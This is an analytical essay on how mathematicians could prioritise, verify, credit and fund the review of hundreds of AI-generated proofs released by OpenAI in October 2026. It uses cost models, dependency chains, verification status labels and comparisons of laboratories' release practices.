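If a hypothetical 100 specialists each gave four hours a week to OpenAI's October release, they could compare its 300 formal statements with the papers in three weeks. At 80 hours per proof, they would then need another 84 weeks to read the 419 unformalized manuscripts. Real specialists couldn't share the work so evenly, because a group theorist can't referee a paper on the Unique Games Conjecture. Henry Wilton named three problems on OpenAI's list that matter to him, including the Cannon conjecture, and wrote in Proofs and Prompts that there were at least ten others. Reading 13 proofs at 80 hours each would take him six months of full-time work.

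Until recently, the queue of results awaiting review was short enough to manage informally. Some time after GPT-5.5 came out, Tao described nearly twenty claimed solutions awaiting assessment on the Erdős problem website as an "unprecedented backlog". The unformalized part of the October release contained about twenty times as many results.

### A rule for ranking papers

A reviewer with limited time can rank papers with a simple formula:

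priority = importance × chance that a check changes what people believe ÷ hours needed

Importance is a matter of judgement, but public scales exist. VibeMathed, a website that catalogues open problems AI has helped to solve, scores each problem by how much mathematicians cared about it before the solution, so publicity about the solution can't raise the score. The Riemann hypothesis gets 100, a conjecture with a subfield organized around it gets 50 to 60, and a typical numbered Erdős problem gets 10. Epoch AI uses tiers instead, and reserves "breakthrough" for results that the median mathematician would want to know about even outside their own area. When in doubt, it picks the lower tier.

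How likely a check is to change readers' minds depends on what they already believe. If they assume a paper is right, only finding an error will change their minds. The table is based on that assumption, and all its inputs are illustrative.

| Paper and next check | Importance | Chance of changing beliefs | Hours | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous and Lean-checked: compare the formal statement with the paper | 60 | 5% | 4 | 0.75 |
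| Famous and unformalized: read the proof | 60 | 20% | 80 | 0.15 |
| Minor and unformalized: read the proof | 10 | 20% | 80 | 0.025 |

The Lean-checked paper comes first because a specialist can finish the remaining check in four hours. After that, the paper drops to the bottom. If reading its written proof has a 0.1% chance of changing anyone's mind about the theorem, the priority is 60 × 0.001 ÷ 80, or 0.00075. A reviewer who only wants to know what is true should therefore do the four-hour check and then go on to another paper.

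Length can matter as much as fame. If the minor paper took 12 hours to read instead of 80, its priority would be 0.17, slightly higher than the famous unformalized paper's. If mathematicians withhold judgement on every unformalized proof, a favourable verdict changes their beliefs as much as an unfavourable one. The chance that a review changes their beliefs is then close to 100%, which raises the famous unformalized paper's priority to 0.75, the same as the statement check's.

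### Papers that rely on other papers

The formula treats every paper as independent, but some of the October manuscripts rely on others. One example is the manuscript on Hilbert's tenth problem. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide whether an equation has a solution in whole numbers, but they couldn't extend this to fractions because nobody had found a suitable formula for picking out the whole numbers among the fractions. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI's model avoided the need for such a formula, but its proof uses two other new results from the release. One is about elliptic curves, and the other is a case of the Fontaine–Mazur conjecture, which connects two distant parts of number theory.

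If each of the *n* papers in a chain is correct with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, then all of them are correct with probability *p*ⁿ.

| Chance that each paper is correct | 1 paper | 2 papers | 3 papers | 5 papers | 10 papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 80% | 80% | 64% | 51% | 33% | 11% |
| 70% | 70% | 49% | 34% | 17% | 3% |

The top and bottom rows correspond to the failure rates of 10% and 30% suggested by the First Proof tests. At those rates, the chance that all three papers behind the Hilbert result are correct would be between 34% and 73% if their errors were independent. They probably aren't, since one model wrote all three papers and may have repeated a mistake. If each paper has an 80% chance of being correct, the chance that all three are correct could be anywhere from 40% to 80%, depending on how the errors overlap. A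 failure would leave the theorem unproved but would not show that it is false.

Checking one paper's main theorem in Lean removes nearly all the doubt about that theorem. In a chain of three papers that each have an 80% chance of being correct, this would raise the chance that all three are correct from 51% to 64%.

Reviewers should usually start with the parts that several papers share. Suppose three papers rely on the same lemma, which takes 20 hours to check and has an 80% chance of being right, while the rest of each paper takes 80 hours. A reviewer who checks the lemma first will spend 20 + 0.8 × 240 = 212 hours on average, because if the lemma is wrong, the other 240 hours are unnecessary. A reviewer who leaves the lemma until last will spend about 260 hours. The ranking formula should therefore count the importance of everything that depends on a shared lemma as part of the lemma's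 own importance.

When a shared result goes unchecked, one mistake can invalidate several papers, as with the three manuscripts that Retraction Watch reported were withdrawn over a single sign error. By contrast, Lean had already checked the October paper on the zeta function, which other manuscripts cite. A laboratory that can't formalize everything at once can save reviewers a lot of time by listing which papers rely on which and formalizing the shared ones first. ProofAtlas, a website where AI agents work together on mathematics, already links claims to their dependencies and to useful failed attempts.

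### What mathematicians read after 6 October

Nobody was in charge of dividing up the October release, so mathematicians improvised. *OpenAI Math Collection*, an index on Lance Fortnow's website, sorts papers by subject. It covers 40 families in theoretical computer science, 37 in combinatorics and 26 selected from other areas such as logic and quantum computing. In each of the first two fields, it skips only one number in OpenAI's sequence of families, so it seems to include nearly everything there rather than only the most important or reliable papers. A computer scientist could use it to find the 73 relevant papers quickly, but still had to decide which to read first.

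Frank Calegari, a number theorist who blogs as Persiflage, published a short digest of some of the results two days after the release. Leech and colleagues quote him calling the zeta-function paper "a very strong intermediate result" that nobody had imagined anyone would prove without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. A specialist's digest like this is a good guide to importance, but not to whether an unformalized proof is correct. Leech and colleagues' own guide comes closer to supplying the inputs of the ranking formula, because it lists the significance, formalization status and originality of each featured result, and whether the work enables follow-ups. An estimate of how long each proof takes to read would make it even more useful.

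The independent rerun of the zeta-function paper's Lean check took mostly machine time, but it added little to a result that was already well verified. Mathematicians would probably have learned more from a few hours spent comparing the formal statements of other famous results with their papers.

Mathematicians traditionally save time by considering who is making a claim. When Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's proposed proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis in November, Calegari wrote on the blog Persiflage that he had heard rumours since about 2017 that Masullo claimed to have proved several other famous conjectures. Calegari had doubted that anything would come of them, but he stressed that he had never met Masullo and that doubt is a healthy response to any such claim. Filtering by reputation is unfair to newcomers, and it hardly works for the October release. Every manuscript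 has the same author, OpenAI, so a reader can't use the name to tell a careful paper from a careless one.

Even a personal request doesn't guarantee that someone will read a proof. Henry Yuen recalls in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that Lijie Chen sent him a write-up of OpenAI's proof a couple of days before he wrote the post. The problem had been one of Yuen's favourites since 2016, but he was busy and didn't get a chance to look at the write-up.

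### VibeMathed's verification ladder

A public catalogue can help reviewers by showing what kind of check each result still needs. VibeMathed gives every entry one of six statuses. The last column below is an inference from the site's definitions.

| Status | Meaning | What a reviewer could add |
|---|---|---|
| Lean-verified | Lean accepts the proof, and someone independent has confirmed the formal statement | An explanation, or missing credit |
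| Independently expert-verified | Named experts with no stake in the claim have endorsed it | A Lean proof |
| Site-confirmed | The problem's main tracker has accepted the claim, or VibeMathed has reproduced the evidence | Any check that the entry's note doesn't mention |
| Lean-checked, statement unaudited | Lean accepts the proof, but nobody independent has confirmed the formal statement | A comparison of the statement with the original problem |
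| Unreviewed | Nobody independent has checked the mathematics | A reading of the proof |
| Contested | Someone disputes the claim, or its authors have withdrawn it | An assessment of the objection |

A reviewer with a free afternoon can look for VibeMathed entries with an unaudited statement, while someone with two free weeks can choose an unreviewed proof. The site used to put all complete Lean proofs in one class, and separating the unaudited ones made its classification much more useful. When Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October, most of OpenAI's Lean-checked results would have belonged in the unaudited class. VibeMathed doesn't rank Lean checks above expert review, because each can catch mistakes that the other misses. It records journal acceptance separately because journals are too slow to keep up.

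By the catalogue's count, AI had helped to solve 14 open problems by the end of 2025, 66 by the end of March 2026, 258 by the middle of the year and 510 by about 9 August. This is roughly 15 new solutions a week in the second quarter and more than 40 a week afterwards. A chart of the data from 6 August shows a rapidly growing gap between the total number of solutions and the number independently verified. Authors generally supplied their own Lean proofs, so for much of this backlog reviewers may need to compare the Lean statements with the original problems rather than read proofs. The site only opened in about July 2026 and added the earlier solutions afterwards. Because it depends on people noticing and submitting results, it may have missed more of the older ones, which would exaggerate the increase.

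### From posting to validation on ProofForum

ProofForum is for results that nobody has checked yet. Trombetti (*ProofForum*, 2026) describes it as a kind of GitHub for proofs, which he is developing with help from friends and colleagues. Someone posts an AI-generated argument, and other mathematicians look for gaps, suggest repairs, identify earlier work and simplify or explain the proof. Some of them may eventually certify that it appears correct. Trombetti hopes that a result will gradually acquire "collective mathematical confidence", regardless of who generated it.

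He has tested the idea by posting AI-generated papers that claim to solve problems from the Kourovka Notebook, a well-known collection in group theory. He hasn't checked every detail, which he considers part of the experiment. He is open about this, but it leaves the hardest work to strangers. Even before anyone reviews the papers, people can use the forum to see which problems an AI system has already attempted and avoid paying to repeat the computation.

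ArXiv requires more of the person who posts. Its policy, announced in January 2023, bars authors from listing a language-model tool as a co-author and makes everyone who signs a paper fully responsible for its contents, whatever tools they used. A mathematician who hasn't checked a proof can't easily accept that responsibility in good conscience. A paper could therefore stay on ProofForum until someone is willing to sign it and post it to arXiv. For formal proofs, Trombetti points to Palomar, a registry of Lean-verified mathematics, but he thinks people would still have to explain what those proofs mean.

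### AI systems as first readers

AI systems could read unformalized papers before people do and point out doubtful passages. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) describes a method that runs several AI checks of the same proof in parallel and rejects the proof if any check reports an error. The method significantly improved performance on many benchmarks without much more computation.

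Several independent checks can help specialists decide what to read first, as this example with invented rates shows. Suppose one check catches half of all fatal errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct proofs. Five independent checks would catch 97% of the fatal errors and flag 23% of the correct proofs. If 20% of the 419 unformalized October manuscripts were wrong, the checks would flag about 81 of the 84 wrong ones and 76 of the 335 correct ones. Specialists could start with 157 specific objections instead of 419 whole proofs, and only about 1% of the unflagged papers would be wrong.

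However, five runs of the same model won't be independent, because they tend to miss the same errors. In the worst case, all five always agree, so they are no better than one run, and about 12% of the unflagged papers would be wrong. Using models from different companies should help, though they may have learned similar weaknesses from similar data.

AI readers do find real errors. In the comments on *OpenAI, updated* (Persiflage, 2026), a reader mentioned that Claude Fable 5.1 had criticized one of Calegari's papers. Calegari read the part of the criticism he could see and agreed that one example contained an error, calling this a "totally valid complaint". He added that humans had already found the error. AI models also helped people find problems in Masullo's draft within hours.

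It is harder to interpret an AI reading that finds no errors. More than two-thirds of the Erdős answers that Aletheia's verifier kept in December 2025 turned out to be wrong. Current models are much better, but Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, warns that AI tools can also produce "equally plausible but incorrect objections", which take time to refute. An objection at least directs the reviewer to a particular step. AI reading is therefore most useful for deciding what people should look at first. A status label should record it separately from expert reading and name the model.

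AI systems might also help judge which proofs contain useful ideas. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose giving a model a candidate solution as a worked example and scoring the solution by whether it helps the model solve related problems whose answers can be verified. They expect a correct solution to help more than an incorrect one, because its method should also work on the related problems. The score doesn't require an expert or a known answer to the original problem. But a correct proof might depend on a trick that works only once, and a failed proof might contain a good idea, so a low score is a poor reason to skip a paper.

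### A work list or an unread pile

A separate unverified tier helps only if people treat it as a list of work to do. Trombetti's project assumes that enough of them will. The October release gives that assumption some support, since it led to three withdrawals and 14 repairs within four days. It isn't clear how many of those problems were found by outside readers rather than OpenAI's own staff.

Other evidence suggests that many papers will wait for review. On 5 August ProofAtlas published a manuscript and a complete Lean package for Sendov's conjecture, a longstanding problem about polynomials. The conjecture is that if all the zeros of a polynomial lie in a disk of radius 1, each zero is within distance 1 of a point where the derivative vanishes. At least a month later, the site still listed the status as "acceptance review open" and showed one review. Since a Lean proof of a famous conjecture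 drew so little recorded attention, an obscure paper without one is likely to draw even less.

Left to Solve, a website where anyone can set an AI agent to work on an open problem, shows how quickly results can accumulate. According to its front page, "a proof checker, not a person" decides whether a proof counts. At one point the page showed a count of 368 Lean proofs, all from the previous 24 hours and mostly of known results, and no solutions to open problems. On 1 December the site reported 2,616 solutions, according to IBTimes UK's *Teenager Builds AI Maths Platform Between Classes* (2026), a profile of the site's founder.

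Richard DeMillo objected the next day in Number 10's *Left to Solve AI Math Claims Face Verification Concerns* (2026) that someone still had to judge thousands of the accepted submissions. He added that many were already classified as addressing the wrong question. Even at one hour each, judging all 2,616 statements would take a full-time specialist more than a year. The site also scores problems by difficulty and promotes a list of "quickest wins", which encourages agents to produce the results that reviewers have least reason to read.

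Lean makes each result quicker to judge, but it doesn't prevent a backlog of results waiting for review. Calegari noted in August that AI can generate a huge number of results that a reasonable journal might have published if humans had written them. Specialists therefore need more reason to read a result than that it is good enough for a journal.

People will probably read famous results out of curiosity and leave most of the others unread. An unread minor paper does little harm until somebody builds on it without noticing that it is unchecked, so reviewers can reasonably leave it alone until someone wants to use the result. This works only if every paper that cites it repeats the warning that it is unchecked, and if the repository distinguishes a paper nobody has opened from one that a specialist has read without finding a mistake.

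### What a reviewer gains by checking

At present, a reviewer has little reason to report a reading that finds no mistake. Other mathematicians will hear about a reviewer who finds a fatal error in a famous paper, but one who spends two weeks confirming a minor theorem usually has nothing to put on a CV, since the laboratory already has the credit for the result. Reviewers are therefore drawn to famous papers and publish few favourable reports, so a paper with no reported errors could have had ten careful readers or none.

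Trombetti wants to record who generated a result, who verified it and who made it understandable, without assuming that they deserve equal credit. He argues that a mathematician who turns fifty AI-written pages into five clear ones has made a real intellectual contribution. Recording partial checks would help too. A note that a named specialist has read the first thirty pages would let the next reader start on page 31 and give the specialist a record of the work.

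Guo's proposal could have the opposite effect. He would subtract from a mathematician's credit everything that standard AI tools can reproduce, even work done by hand, and he lists checking medium-length deductions among the things those tools do well. A student who verified a long proof line by line might therefore get almost no credit, although Guo does give credit for taking mathematical responsibility. The rule makes sense for judging a new paper's originality, but it would be a bad way to reward reviewing, because other people benefit from an independent check even when a machine could have done part of it.

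The Harvard summit's proposals for crediting exposition would help established reviewers only if hiring committees adopted them. Students have the more immediate problem of becoming established, and Henry Bradford wrote in Proofs and Prompts that mathematicians need to agree on a realistic way for young scholars to do this. Calegari expects the rules for credit to "evolve organically" and thinks today's disputes will soon look peculiar, but some students will be applying for jobs before then.

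The organizers of the Caltech Mathathon tried to attract students to work on existing proofs. They originally planned for 100 teams to use AI on open conjectures, with $1 million in computing credits from Anthropic and a matching pledge from OpenAI. After thousands of people signed a letter of protest, the organizers and some of their critics agreed that teams would look for new proofs of old results instead, Quanta Magazine reported. Teams now have 40 hours to work, and some then spend two months revising and writing up their results with mentors. One of the organizers, Brian Zhao, has begun a list of long, hard-to-understand proofs, including one of more than 250 pages from 1963. He said that 2,000 people had applied to take part or judge. The original plan may have attracted many of them, but a similar event for the October manuscripts could give students a reason to read the proofs and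 a mentor to vouch for what they found.

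## Who should pay for checking

Mathematicians are seldom paid to review AI-written proofs. A laboratory that releases a proof without formalizing it saves the cost of formalization, and specialists check the proof on their own time. Willison (2026) understood OpenAI to have spent less than $2,000 on each of its ten August results, at the token prices for GPT-5.6 Sol. At an illustrative rate of $100 an hour, the 80 hours that the cost model allows for reading one proof are worth $8,000. Lean had checked the August results, so nobody needed to read them for correctness. But if a paper cost $2,000 to produce and came without a Lean proof, its reader would bear four-fifths of the combined $10,000 cost.

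AGMAI's members take no pay, and Hairer adds that the Institute for Advanced Study provides their technical, legal and communications support. This protects the group's independence, but it also means that OpenAI got nine leading researchers' advice on releasing results for free.

### What AGMAI asks for before release

AGMAI says laboratories should do most of the preparation, partly because language models make it easy for them to improve a first draft substantially. A laboratory has to search the literature only once, whereas readers of a paper with missing citations may each have to repeat the search. AGMAI says the paper should cite whoever first had an idea, even if the model found it independently. The write-up should also avoid the wordy reasoning and odd terminology that can make AI drafts nearly incomprehensible. AGMAI acknowledges that models may not reach human standards, but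 says laboratories should still do the best they can and then support the mathematicians who finish the work.

For each result, a laboratory should disclose the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. AGMAI also strongly encourages the laboratory to publish the unedited first output. A laboratory that releases many results at once should explain how it chose the problems and how many others of comparable difficulty the model failed to solve.

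OpenAI says it drew on this advice for its 6 October release. The table compares the advice with the release, using OpenAI's announcement and what mathematicians found in the repository.

| AGMAI's request | What OpenAI did | How far this met the request |
|---|---|---|
| Search the literature and cite earlier ideas | Promised better citations in future releases | Partly at best |
| Write readable papers | Released papers of very uneven quality and promised improvement | Partly |
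| Formalize to community standards, or state how far the work has got | Formalized about 300 main results and put a general warning in the README | Partly |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository and said it was exploring alternatives | No, though it did keep a record of changes |
| Disclose the model, prompts, reasoning, time and cost for each result | Described an unnamed internal model, published ten reasoning summaries and gave an average computing figure | Mostly not |
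| Explain the choice of problems and count comparable failures | Gave the approximate number of problems attempted, but no list | Partly |
| Fund human understanding | Promised workshops, conferences and special programs | Yes in principle, with no amount yet |

The ten summaries would cover fewer than 3% of the 372 result families, even if each covered a different one. The average of three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing is also of little use to someone reading a particular paper. A specialist would like to know whether the model found the proof in twenty minutes or after a week of failed attempts, since this may help show where the argument is delicate.

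Counting failures also raises the model time per result. If the model spent three hours on each of the roughly 4,000 problems, it used about 12,000 hours in total, or 32 hours for each result family. That is still less than 80 hours of expert reading, but it is ten times the published average. In August, Willison had complained that OpenAI gave the cost of its successes without saying how many other problems it had paid to attempt without success, and he had asked to see the prompts. OpenAI's October figure for attempted problems was therefore an improvement, although it did not show whether the unsolved problems were as hard as the solved ones.

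OpenAI rejected AGMAI's first request, to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. It wrote that continuing these evaluations was important for developing scientific tools faster. It also said it was working to release the model, which would eventually meet part of AGMAI's concern about access.

### The Simons Foundation money

AGMAI wants laboratories to fund the people who interpret the proofs after their release, with more support for more important and complex results. It wants existing nonprofit institutions with procedures for awarding grants to choose the recipients, rather than AGMAI itself or the laboratories.

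Nine days after its October release, OpenAI pledged $5 million to a $15 million effort to help mathematicians adapt to AI. The Simons Foundation (2026), a private funder of mathematics and science, announced the effort on 15 October. Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) and Stenlund's *OpenAI försöker blidka arga matematiker* (2026) both confirm OpenAI's share and connect the pledge with mathematicians' criticism of the company.

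The $15 million is a mixture of cash and resources. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026), the foundation will award support through a proposal process, for workshops, conferences and other activities that help researchers assess AI-assisted results and develop standards for reviewing them. EconoTimes found no separate amounts for Anthropic or the foundation. A later report, 凤凰网's *1500万美元！OpenAI联手Anthropic，请数学家给AI“验卷”* (2026), puts Anthropic's contribution at $5 million, including funding, computing and access to Claude. It describes OpenAI's $5 million as money, with models and computing in addition. If those additions don't count towards the total, the foundation is providing the remaining $5 million.

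This arrangement follows AGMAI's advice about who should choose the recipients. By the cost model's estimate of 34,720 hours, reviewing the whole October release at $100 an hour would cost about $3.5 million, less than OpenAI's pledge alone. But the money is for AI mathematics in general, and a specialist with a full teaching schedule doesn't have 80 hours to spare, even for pay. A grant that paid someone else to teach her course might do more for reviewing than another conference would. A single sum also doesn't grow when a laboratory releases more papers, so it gives the laboratory no reason to hold back weak ones.

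Grants are slow too. The Simons Foundation posted its call for *Targeted Grants to Math+AI Institutes* (2026) on 19 October, with applications due on 1 December, eight weeks after OpenAI's release. Whether or not the call draws on the $15 million, it came too late to fund anyone who needed to check a proof in October.

### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind do

Anthropic has paid for formalization in its best-known releases but left much of the explanation to others. Its proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis came as complete Lean code, but the Riemann proof had no conventional paper. By AGMAI's standards, Anthropic did better than OpenAI on formalization and worse on readability. Anthropic also uses models that outsiders can't use. In September, Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported that an unreleased research version of Claude had made a major improvement on decades-old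 work on the Riemann hypothesis.

Much of Anthropic's other support for scientists is access to its products. Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) describes a program that has given researchers free Claude credits since May 2025. The program now works with 20 foundations, institutions and research groups, and supports mathematics among several other fields. The credits are a step towards the equitable access that AGMAI wants, but mathematicians outside the selected projects still have to pay.

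Google DeepMind's study of 700 open Erdős problems is a good example of counting failures. Experts graded the answers before publication and found 137 wrong, so readers didn't have to discover those errors themselves. The company announced results from AlphaProof, a system that writes proofs in Lean, in July 2024 but didn't publish the full method until more than a year later. These cases are too few to show that Google DeepMind has a settled release policy, but they show that a laboratory can pay for formalization or expert grading before it publishes.

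### Costs imposed on other people

In economics, a "negative externality" is a cost that an activity imposes on people who had no part in the decision. AGMAI applies the term to laboratories' use of mathematical results to promote their models. The laboratories get the publicity, while mathematicians have to check the work and find the missing citations. AHM, the association that opposes the laboratories' approach, called the release of over 700 files at once "a demonstration of power". The Harvard CMSA summit was more welcoming to AI, but also expected that changes to hiring and reviewing might "temporarily place greater burdens on faculty".

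Most people don't have to read the papers. 凤凰网 reports that Justin Solomon of MIT gave up on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof in its opening pages, which took him little time. Someone working on the same problem can't give up so easily. Before submitting a paper, she has to find out whether OpenAI's manuscript already contains her theorem. A referee may reject her work as old news even if nobody has checked the earlier proof, and ignoring the manuscript won't make the problem count as unsolved again.

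A mathematician who solves a colleague's problem may make years of the colleague's work redundant, and nobody expects her to pay compensation. A rule that made laboratories pay damages for every problem they solved first would also punish successful mathematicians. The complaint against laboratories is much stronger when they release unfinished work. A human author normally checks her proof, looks up earlier papers and answers questions about the argument. A laboratory that skips these jobs leaves them to its readers, and it can do this with several hundred proofs in a day.

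Everyone can use a correct theorem for free, and the public benefit may be far greater than the cost of checking it. That is a good reason to want the theorem published, but it doesn't settle who should pay for the checking. If the public gains $100,000 from a result and one specialist spends two unpaid weeks confirming it, the release was worthwhile, but the specialist still lost two weeks of paid work. The public benefit is also a reason not to demand too much of laboratories. If releasing a proof became very expensive, a company could keep it private, and mathematicians would go on working on a problem that the company had already solved.

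If laboratories pay for checking, their money may steer the field. A grant program for understanding AI results draws people away from questions that no laboratory has worked on. Researchers given free computing also learn to depend on the donor's tools. In Columbia News' *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, a Leiden Declaration co-author worries about a distorted picture of what mathematics is for, since its primary goal is to expand human understanding.

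The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which grew out of a conference in September 2025, recommends public funding to put universities on a more equal footing with companies, according to Scientific American. Public money would reduce the companies' influence. But if governments paid for routine checks that a company had skipped, taxpayers would be subsidizing its publicity.

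Giving the money to an independent foundation solves part of this problem. The Simons Foundation can reject a proposal that OpenAI would like, and it can fund work that embarrasses the company. But a laboratory can steer research without awarding grants. OpenAI chose which experts to approach as shepherds for its three results of 26 October. They were free to criticize its work, as the Yang–Mills group did, but having the company choose them fits poorly with AGMAI's principle that the community should lead the development of understanding.

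Some critics think mathematicians should put less effort into resisting these changes. profbachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, argues that the declaration is mainly about preserving the culture of mathematics rather than its values. He would prefer new forms of recognition and new ways of evaluating machine-generated results. Mathematicians probably need both, whatever the laboratories do. But somebody has to pay for them, and departments that change their standards will do so partly because of papers they didn't commission.

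### Requiring the releaser to formalize first

If laboratories had to formalize results before releasing them, they would take over much of the cost of checking. The sign error behind OpenAI's three withdrawals shows the work involved. According to 凤凰网, the paper's convention required −1 at a point where the proof used +1. With the correct sign, a count that the proof took to be zero was nonzero, so a theorem the proof relied on no longer applied. To catch the error, a reader has to remember the convention and check it at that point. Formalization would have exposed the false step, and OpenAI would have paid for the work.

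In the cost model, formal proofs of all 419 unformalized results would replace 33,520 hours of reading with 1,676 hours of comparing statements. It seems fair for the laboratory to pay for these proofs, because it chooses how many papers to release and gets the credit for them. Paying would also give it a reason to drop weak papers before formalizing them. Other people would still have to check novelty and learn the ideas, and requiring formal proofs without exception would delay results in fields that Mathlib covers poorly.

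The same rule would be much harder on people without large computing budgets. A doctoral student might be able to pay for the few personal subscriptions needed to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, but few departments could afford the million dollars or more that formalizing the Navier–Stokes proof may have cost. The rule would make least sense for a mathematician who wrote a proof herself and can defend it in a seminar. AGMAI avoids this problem by asking for formalization only when a laboratory releases a proof that its own people don't understand.

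A requirement based on volume would be fairer to an amateur who gets a proof from a public model and can't follow it. His paper takes as long to read as one of OpenAI's, but he usually has only one or two. Suppose anyone could release five unformalized papers a year with a status label, and then had to formalize each further paper or pay for 80 hours of reading. The amateur would owe nothing, while OpenAI would have to formalize its other 414 papers or pay for 33,120 hours of reading, about $3.3 million at $100 an hour. A repository could count papers by who paid for the computing, to stop a company from avoiding the requirement by dividing its papers among its employees.

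Laboratories could also pay for other people's formalizations. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will offer tools and computing to researchers who receive Simons support. This would help a small group meet a Lean requirement, but the group would then depend on the companies whose releases had made the requirement seem necessary. Independent funders can reduce that dependence by paying for shared tools. MIT News describes 29 projects that won AI for Math grants from Renaissance Philanthropy and the trading firm XTX Markets. Better public tools would make formalization less expensive for amateurs as well as laboratories.
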